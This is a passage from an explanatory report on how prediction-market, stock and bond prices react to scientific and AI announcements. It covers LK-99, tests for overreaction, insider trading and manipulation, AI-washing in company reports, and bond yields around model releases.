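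akrolsmir, who works on Manifold and made the largest profit in its LK-99 market, worth about $2,000, agreed that the price had been too high. New users arriving from Twitter had outweighed experienced traders for a week or so. Some of the regulars weren't using physics either. In *my current lk99 questions*, a trader admits to having bet on "nontechnical priors and market sentiment reckoning". The trader then tried to do a proper Bayesian calculation, but gave up because the most important quantities were too uncertain.

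Hindsight makes these criticisms look stronger than they are. On 31 July the same blog, in *Surely Nobody's Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck*, had called the question difficult and "without an obvious prior", and had found it encouraging that two big markets were within a percentage point of each other. An event with a 40% chance of happening is also more likely not to happen.

The rules of two markets on LK-99 suggest that at least one was mispriced before anyone knew the answer. Manifold's *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* (2023) required one convincing demonstration by the end of 2024. Polymarket's contract, which Scrapbox's *Polymarket* reproduces, required two independent replications by the end of 2023. Almost any result that resolved Polymarket's contract to yes would also have resolved Manifold's to yes, and Manifold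 allowed an extra year. Polymarket's price should therefore have been clearly lower, but it peaked at least as high. When markets with different rules reach similar prices, their traders may be reading the same posts.

Metaculus showed a much lower figure in July because its main question was whether the first replication attempt would succeed. Another question was only whether someone would publish an attempt before 4 August. Forecasters gave that a 52% chance, and it resolved Yes on 1 August, according to Metaculus' *Will an attempted replication of LK-99 superconductivity be published before August 4* (2023). A reader who saw that result in a headline could easily have mistaken it for good news about LK-99.

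Betting against the hype earned little for the effort. Astral Codex Ten describes a $100 bet on Kalshi's contract that made $30 and would have been larger if the deposit hadn't taken so long. Prices on such questions depend on who is betting that week. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* likewise explains that demand, not expert opinion, sets these prices.

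### Prices around AI claims

The record of how prices respond to AI claims is much less complete. One of the better documented cases is the Olympiad contract that fell after two perfect scores, though it fell more because of its rules than because of AI. The price on P versus NP moved far more when it jumped after the Riemann proof, but the published account gives only the starting and ending prices.

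There seems to be no usable price history for Navier–Stokes from the days around OpenAI's announcement. The closest contract was on whether a team including Google DeepMind would publish a solution by 2027. Its creator quoted a June 2025 newspaper article that called a solution "imminent", and Demis Hassabis's prediction in January 2025 that one would come within a year to a year and a half.

| Saved copy of the contract's page | Price | Total traded |
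|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 22% | 165 mana |
| December 2025 | 22% | 906 mana |
| March 2026 | 13% | About 1,100 mana |

The traders evidently doubted that a result was "imminent", and they became more doubtful as months passed without one. But the total amount traded in 2025 was less than the 1,000 mana a new Manifold user received for free, so the price probably reflects the opinion of a few hobbyists. It also wouldn't have shown what traders thought of OpenAI's proof, since the contract was about another team.

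In late 2025, David Budden claimed to have a Lean proof about Navier–Stokes. Another Manifold market, *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim*, separated the ways the claim might fail. Traders put the chance of a validated proof at 2%. They gave 35% to Budden publishing no working proof by the end of January, 31% to an incomplete proof, and 24% to code that proved the wrong statement. This market was also thin, with 2,400 mana traded, but its list of possible failures would have helped a forecaster estimate a false-alarm rate even without the percentages.

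News from outside a laboratory can produce a clearer record of how prices respond. When the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in 2026, Polymarket's price on the company reaching a $500 billion valuation that year fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%, according to *Mantic Monday*. The recovery could mean that traders had overreacted or that better news arrived in the meantime, and a single price history isn't enough to tell which.

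### A test for overreaction

Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a way of separating them in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). It is the same rule that forecasters can use to check their own records, applied here to daily prices. For a settled contract whose opening price *p* was its true probability:

average sum of squared price changes = *p*(1 − *p*)

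If each price is the best available estimate of an event's probability, the expected next change is always zero, and the squared price changes add up on average to the expected square of the final price minus the square of the opening price. If the opening price is *p*, the final price is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its square averages *p*. The squared changes therefore add up on average to *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*).

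Suppose a contract opens at 20%, rises to 60% after an announcement, falls to 15% when experts object, and settles at zero.

| Change | Squared |
|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.160 |
| 0.60 to 0.15 | 0.203 |
| 0.15 to 0 | 0.023 |
| Total | 0.385 |

The expected total is 0.16, and this contract's total of 0.385 is more than twice that. The difference is weak evidence of mispricing by itself. A correctly priced contract that stayed at 20% until the answer arrived would have a total of 0.64 if it won and 0.04 if it lost. These totals average 0.16, but one in five such contracts would win and have the higher total.

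Fifty contracts would be much more informative. If they were independent and all behaved like the contract whose price stays the same until it resolves, their average total would rarely exceed 0.23, so an average of 0.385 would be strong evidence of overreaction. But AI contracts often respond to the same news, so fifty of them may provide much less evidence than fifty independent ones.

The test also detects underreaction. A price that goes from 20% to 60% in one step adds 0.16 to the total, but the same rise in two steps of 20 points adds only 0.08. If prices generally drift towards the right level, as in the basketball games, totals will tend to be too low.

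A researcher has to choose carefully which prices to use in the test. If trades alternate between buyers paying 42 cents and sellers accepting 38, the last traded price will bounce up and down although nobody has changed their mind. Each bounce adds 0.0016 to the sum of squared price changes, so a hundred of them add 0.16. Using the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask largely avoids this problem.

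The same fall in price can look like underreaction or overreaction, depending on the starting price. If the LK-99 prices from the peak onwards are taken as 45%, 10%, 5%, 1% and zero, the squared price changes add up to 0.13, about half the expected 0.25, which looks like underreaction. If traders had started at 10% before the excitement, the total would be 0.25 against an expected 0.09, which looks like overreaction. Most Manifold markets open at a default of 50%, which isn't anybody's estimate, so a researcher should start counting only after people have traded for a while.

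The formula also assumes that contracts opening at 20 cents win 20% of the time. If they win only 15% of the time, because people overpay for longshots, the contract that stays at 20 cents until it resolves has an average total of 0.13. A researcher who didn't check this could mistake a starting price that was too high for underreaction.

### Employees who bet

Some traders know about an announcement before it happens. In the week before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that the company would release a new model by the 13th. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that four of them together made over $13,000. Nobody has shown who owned the accounts. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions around OpenAI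 events since March 2023 as suspicious. Unusual Whales relied on signs such as the age of an account and the size of its bets, which a lucky newcomer could also show.

OpenAI has confirmed that it fired an employee who broke company policy by using its confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company hasn't disclosed what the employee bet on, so the public evidence that laboratory staff have traded on release dates is still circumstantial.

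The most detailed allegations concern Google's search data. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, with using unpublished figures to win more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. They allege that he first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar to be the year's most searched-for person, then placed new bets when internal data showed another singer ahead (WCBI, *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million*, 2026). *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026) reports that he staked $2.75 million across 25 outcomes and that another trader noticed the pattern first. Google put him on leave. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

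Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that the exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi had courted people with inside information, describing their bets as a useful "signal". By the time of the Google case, Polymarket was boasting of its cooperation with prosecutors and had rewritten its rules on inside information.

#### Whether insiders make prices more accurate

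Defenders of insider trading argue that it helps everyone who reads prices without betting. If the allegations in the Google case are true, a reader could have learned from the price roughly what Google's own data showed.

Critics reply that insiders drive other people away. A model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom (1985) shows how. Suppose a release has a 50% chance of happening by Friday, and one trader in ten is an employee who knows the answer. The rest are equally likely to buy or sell, whatever the answer. To break even, a professional trader who offers to deal with anyone has to sell Yes at 55 cents and buy it at 45, because employees buy only when the answer is Yes and sell only when it is No. If four traders in ten are employees, the prices become 70 and 30.

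This example supports both sides of the argument. With more insiders, each trade is more informative, so a single purchase raises the probability to 70% instead of 55%. But ordinary traders lose an average of 20 cents per trade, so many will stop trading, and some of those who leave might have known something useful that the employees didn't.

An insider with enough authority could also influence the outcome, for example by delaying a release by a week to win a bet. And a well-informed market can reveal what a company or its partners had agreed to keep private. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes how someone who knew of a statement on AI risk created a market about it in May 2023, before the organisers published the statement.

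Insiders are most likely to improve prices on near-term questions, which matter least for judging long-term progress. An employee may know for certain that a model will be released on Thursday, but doesn't know whether AI will do most mathematical research by 2030. Much of the money is bet on near-term questions. The Information reported nearly $10 million of bets on one OpenAI model in a single week.

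A forecaster who suspects insider trading should also avoid counting the same news twice. If a price rises from 30% to 70% in the days before an announcement, traders may have acted on the result that the laboratory then publishes. A forecaster who already moved to 70% because of the price should make only a small further change when the announcement confirms the result.

### People who want to move the price

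A laboratory's supporters might buy contracts to make a breakthrough look likely, especially if journalists quote the price. In a market with under $1,000 of liquidity, this would cost very little compared with what a company hopes to raise in a share sale. Nobody appears to have caught a laboratory doing this.

In an early experiment, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006) paid some participants in a laboratory market to push the price in a particular direction. The market stayed as accurate as before, because the other traders expected the bias and adjusted the prices they would accept. Chen and colleagues cite later work suggesting that manipulators can even improve accuracy, because they give better-informed people a reason to trade against them.

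Real markets now allow much larger bets than those experiments did. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) used a computer simulation to study a "whale", a trader with far more money than the others. The simulated traders bet on an election. At each step they received a noisy signal of public opinion, revised their estimates, and bought or sold according to their budgets and risk tolerance. The researchers then added a whale whose estimate was biased.

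The whale could temporarily shift the price. The shift was roughly proportional to both the whale's share of the market's money and the size of its error. It lasted longer when the other traders learned slowly or copied the market price instead of trusting their own signals.

The recovery depends on the simulated traders getting fresh evidence about the truth at every step, much as election bettors get new opinion polls. Someone betting on whether a laboratory will build human-level AI by 2030 may wait months for evidence as good, and in the meantime the price itself may be the most visible news. Traders would then often copy the price and be slow to correct it. The random trades on Manifold affected prices for weeks, which also suggests that correction is slow.

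It is also hard to tell a manipulator from a confident trader. In 2024 a French bettor put about $45 million on Donald Trump to win the US presidential election, temporarily raising Trump's price on Polymarket. Some people suspected manipulation, but Trump won and the bettor made a large profit. If one account caused most of a jump, the forecaster should treat the jump as one person's strong opinion and look for the reasons behind it.

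### Whether markets trust companies' goals too much

Many AI contracts depend on whether a company will do what it has said it intends to do. Chen and colleagues found that people put too much faith in similar promises. They studied 6,150 markets on Manifold in which 1,660 users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday, and compared them with markets about events outside the creator's life.

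The personal markets resolved Yes 4.4 percentage points less often than their final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for the others. Some of that difference arose because the two kinds of market had different prices. The difference was 2.2 points between markets at the same price, and 1.9 points among markets made by the same people.

Traders other than the person with the goal caused the overpricing of personal goals. It was absent when the markets opened, appeared within a day, and also arose where that person never traded. On ordinary questions, traders soon pushed the price down towards the rate at which such things usually happen, but on personal goals they largely failed to. They didn't overprice outcomes the person would have wanted to avoid, such as falling ill, so a general bias towards Yes doesn't fully explain the error. The person with the goal supplied 38% of the eventual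 movement towards the right answer, compared with 9% for creators of ordinary markets.

A laboratory's goals resemble these in that the company controls much of the outcome, knows how the work is going, and supplies the date that everyone else starts from. Outsiders with no record of similar projects to consult may anchor on the company's plan. If they do, Chen and colleagues' results suggest that prices on such goals are somewhat too high until an insider trades or shares what they know.

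The study's comparison group is evidence against this, because it included questions about technology releases and was nearly accurate as a whole. Chen and colleagues didn't report those questions separately, so the group's good average could hide a bias about companies. But traders have reasons to be more skeptical of a company than of a fellow user. They can look up its missed deadlines, they feel less need to be encouraging, and on the exchanges they have real money at stake. The few people who priced DeepMind's "imminent" solution at 22% were not too trusting.

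Even if the bias extended to companies, correcting for it would make little difference. A correction based on earlier personal markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, because the main problem was that prices didn't distinguish well between people who would succeed and people who would fail. Subtracting two to four points from the price of a contract on OpenAI's goal for March 2028 would change it by less than the gap between the buying and selling prices in many thin markets. A forecaster would probably gain more by finding out whether the company is on schedule.

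## How share and bond prices respond to announcements

Prices in prediction markets on AI are often wrong because few people trade there. Shares and government bonds trade in far larger amounts, and economists have spent decades measuring how their prices respond to news. If publicity alone can move even those prices, heavy trading doesn't guarantee that investors have judged an announcement correctly. Unlike prediction-market contracts, shares and bonds also don't pay their owners for being right about a technical claim.

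### Measuring a reaction

Much of what happens to a share on any given day has nothing to do with the company. Economists allow for this with an event study. They estimate how the share usually moves with the whole market, predict its return on the day of the news, and subtract:

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market's movement

If a laboratory's shares usually move 1.5% for every 1% move in the market, and the market rises 2% on the day the laboratory announces a breakthrough, the predicted return on the shares is 3%. If the shares rise 7% that day, the abnormal return is 4%.

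That 4% could still be chance. If the shares' abnormal return on an ordinary day is typically about 3% in either direction, a single 4% rise is weak evidence of a reaction. In an average over 30 unrelated announcements, chance would typically account for only about half a percentage point, so an average of 4% would be very strong evidence.

Economists often add up abnormal returns over several days, because news can leak early and investors can be slow to understand it. But returns over a longer period also reflect more unrelated news.

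### Shares that rose without news

In May 1998, the Sunday New York Times published an article about two drugs that had shrunk tumours in mice by cutting off the tumours' blood supply. The drugs belonged to EntreMed, a small American biotechnology company whose shares had closed at about $12 on Friday. On Monday the shares opened at $85 and closed near $52, about 330% above Friday's close.

Nature had published the research more than five months earlier, the previous November, and newspapers, including the New York Times itself, had covered it then. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*, the shares rose 28% to $15.25 when the Nature study appeared. They had lost that gain by the Friday before the article. EntreMed's finance chief said the shares soared because the article made more people aware of the research, not because of new findings.

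EntreMed's shares closed above $30 in each of the next three weeks, and other biotechnology shares rose too. Either the old price or the new one was badly wrong, and the prices alone aren't enough to tell which. If investors had undervalued the drugs in November and the article corrected their mistake, then the price had been far too low for five months while anyone could read the study.

*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) found that companies that changed their names to Internet-related ".com" names had cumulative abnormal returns of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar regardless of how much business a company did on the Internet, and prices did not drift back down afterwards. Investors may have taken a new name as a sign that a company planned to move online, but 74% is a large gain for a plan alone.

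Investors rewarded companies for adding ".com" to their names while Internet shares were fashionable, and for removing it after those shares crashed in mid-2000. On his website, Rau describes a follow-up study in which companies that removed it had abnormal returns of about 64% over sixty days.

Some forecasters wait a few weeks to see whether a price rise lasts. This helps them ignore brief excitement, but the EntreMed and ".com" gains both lasted for weeks, so waiting wouldn't have protected them.

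### Talk about AI in company reports

Companies now have a similar incentive to mention AI. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, counted passages about AI in the regulatory filings of S&P 500 companies. Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, the number of such passages per filing rose 6.3-fold, but the number describing AI already in use at the company rose only 3.3-fold, so the proportion describing actual use fell from about 26% to 13%. The other passages weren't necessarily hype, since some described plans or risks.

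Investors seem to reward companies' talk about AI at first. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, studied companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025. They scored each company's AI rhetoric by combining how often its reports used AI terms with an AI model's rating of how much its investor slides exaggerated. They scored its actual investment in AI from patents, AI-related assets and the pay of technical staff. A company's rhetoric did not predict its later investment. Companies with high rhetoric scores had positive abnormal returns for the first three to six months and negative ones over the following six to twelve months.

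Some professional investors recognized the exaggeration. Social security funds and large mutual funds, which often inspect companies in person, reduced their holdings in the companies whose talk most exceeded their actual investment. Analysts then downgraded these companies, and small investors sold their shares.

Wen and Guo also summarise a study of American companies by Li (2025). Talk about AI raised returns around earnings announcements, but only real AI activity was associated with above-normal returns over the next 180 trading days. These share prices apparently moved too far at first, whereas prices on Kalshi's basketball games had tended to move too little, possibly because everybody understands a score the same way, while investors need months to find out whether a company uses the AI it talks about.

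The rhetoric score depends on an AI model's judgement of what counts as exaggeration. Like other research on AI-washing, these results are better evidence about vague claims of "using AI" than about a laboratory's published proof.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese laboratories' releases show how differently investors can react to models that both came close to the best of their time. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares the changes in share prices:

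| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia, which makes AI chips | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI, a Chinese laboratory | No price | −35.1% |
| MiniMax, a Chinese laboratory | No price | −17.1% |
| Alibaba, a Chinese conglomerate with its own AI models | +2.9% | −0.7% |

These are actual returns, not abnormal ones. If Nvidia's shares usually moved twice as much as the market, their predicted return would be −3% in both periods. Their abnormal return would be −14% after R1 and −1.6% after Kimi K3.

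Investors reacted to R1 mainly because of its low cost. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (short chunks of text) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also said that training R1's base model cost under $6 million, compared with an outside estimate of $79 million for GPT-4. Investors inferred that laboratories would need fewer chips.

That inference has not held up so far. Taboga reports that demand for AI chips did not decline over the next eighteen months, as use of both Chinese and American models grew. The cost figures came mostly from DeepSeek itself, and later analyses questioned them. R1 did roughly match o1 on mathematics and science tests, so a forecaster who treated Nvidia's 17% fall as a judgment of R1's abilities would have reached a reasonable conclusion, but only by chance.

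Nvidia's fall also came several days after R1's release. Taboga attributes the delay to investors waiting for outside analyses and figures on how many people were using R1. The timing also fits the explanation suggested by EntreMed's history, that investors paid attention only when everybody else did.

Kimi K3's cost was not a comparable surprise, since running a standard set of tests on it cost 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Share prices fell most at rival Chinese laboratories, especially Zhipu, which fell 35%. Zhipu's GLM 5.2 had been the highest-scoring model that anyone could download, and its customers now had a better alternative. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish downloadable models, but they have large businesses outside AI, and none of their shares fell by more than 1.3%. Anyone who took Zhipu's fall as a sign that AI progress was faltering would have moved their forecast in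 the wrong direction.

Over the next few weeks, Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them, and American companies released new products. These developments affected the companies' profits but had no bearing on whether Kimi K3 was as capable as Moonshot claimed.

Other news makes the July figures hard to interpret. Investors were already reassessing chip companies, fighting between the United States and Iran had escalated again, and many companies were reporting their earnings. Subtracting the market's movement removes only the effect of news that moved shares in general, so the reassessment of chip companies could easily explain Nvidia's abnormal return of −1.6%, but it is a much less plausible explanation for a 35% fall at a company that develops AI models.

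Comparison with companies that the news should not affect can show whether a market reaction is specific to the companies it should affect. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined trading in 31 companies around 24 February 2026, one of several dates chosen to show how shares respond to news about AI agents. Trading roughly doubled both at eight service companies that AI agents might threaten and at the seven companies chosen for comparison. The increase at the service companies was therefore poor evidence that AI agents threatened them in particular.

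Averaging over many announcements is another way to reduce the influence of unrelated news. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases by leading laboratories and finds that, in the days around a release, the shares most sensitive to AI did better on average than the least sensitive ones. So investors do respond to model releases, but the average doesn't show whether they responded by the right amount.

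### Bond yields around model releases

A share price can change because investors expect different profits or because they value future money differently. A US government bond pays a fixed amount, so its price depends mostly on how investors value future money. Economists usually describe a bond's price by its yield, the annual return to someone who buys the bond and holds it until it matures. A bond that pays $100 in ten years and costs $67.56 now yields 4% a year. If its price rises to $68.21, the yield falls to 3.9%.

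In theory, extreme expectations about AI should raise bond yields. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who fear that AI will kill everyone. If they buy fewer bonds, prices fall and yields rise.

The July 2026 revision of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Long-term bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and were still lower about six weeks later. The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had the model.

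Andrews and Farboodi checked whether chance could explain the falls by drawing 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. They also split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for general AI earlier or later around the release. The table gives the probability, corrected for the number of bonds tested, of changes at least as extreme as those observed if releases had no effect.

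| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 when Metaculus dates moved earlier | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 when Metaculus dates moved later | 97.6% | 74.4% |

The evidence of an effect is fairly strong for the 17 releases that forecasters took as signs of faster progress, but the other 13 show no sign of one. A second test, which kept the release dates but shifted the bond data in time, gave weaker results. Leaving out any one release made little difference, but leaving out certain combinations of two or three made the result statistically insignificant.

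The first version of the study covered releases in 2023 and 2024. Andrews and Farboodi later added releases from 2025 and found that yields also fell around that year's signs of faster progress. This makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke, although they also changed their method and their list of laboratories.

#### What the falls might mean

In the simplest economic model, a lower yield means investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance, has become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have had to lower expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or 3 points of probability. They acknowledge that these figures may seem surprisingly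 large, especially as yields fell when forecasters thought AI was advancing faster.

Bond yields may fall even if investors expect faster growth. AI may enrich shareholders while bond buyers expect to earn less and so save more. Or most of the gains may go to the wealthy, who save a larger part of their income and put some of it into bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) argues that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, which would also lower yields. However, the cost of insuring against a US government default changed little around the releases, which is some evidence against this last explanation.

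Björkegren (2025) found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that bond yields fell around releases of models that companies kept under their own control, but rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

Bond yields fell after model releases, so bond prices rose. The direction is easy to get wrong, and MIT Sloan, the business school at Andrews's university, published a summary stating that prices fell.

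Andrews and Farboodi's results suggest that investors take seriously the possibility that AI will have very large effects. But a forecaster who sees yields fall after the next release can't tell whether investors now expect faster growth, slower growth or less danger. Share prices don't help answer this either, because neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price showed a clear pattern around the same 30 releases.

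### When a forecaster can use a price movement

To get a probability from a share price, a forecaster has to know how much the claim would be worth to the company if it were true:

change in the company's value = change in the claim's probability × value the claim adds if true

Suppose a $100 billion company announces a breakthrough and its shares have an abnormal return of 2%, worth $2 billion. If a real breakthrough would add $20 billion to the company's value, investors have raised their estimate of the probability that it is real by 10 percentage points, or by 50 points if it would add only $4 billion. If investors expect the publicity alone to bring in $2 billion of business, they may not have changed that estimate.

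The value of a scientific result is especially hard to estimate. Anthropic can't sell a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, so even if investors were certain the proof was correct, it would affect the company's share price only by changing their expectations about Claude's future uses.

Share prices are most useful for questions about money, such as how much companies will spend on chips or what a laboratory will be worth at the end of the year. The fall in Nvidia's share price in January 2025 was relevant to a forecast of chip sales, even though investors turned out to be too pessimistic.

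On a technical question, a change in a share price, like a change in a prediction-market price, is new evidence only if investors knew something that the announcement didn't contain. They might have tested the model or spoken to its customers. Suppose a laboratory claims that its new model can replace most call-centre workers, and investors have had a week to try it. A forecaster thinks the claim is 20% likely to be true. She thinks call-centre companies' shares would have a 50% chance of falling sharply if it were true and a 30% chance if it were false, because publicity alone can frighten investors.

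A sharp fall would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 and raise the probability from 20% to 29%. If the shares held steady, the probability would drop to 15%.
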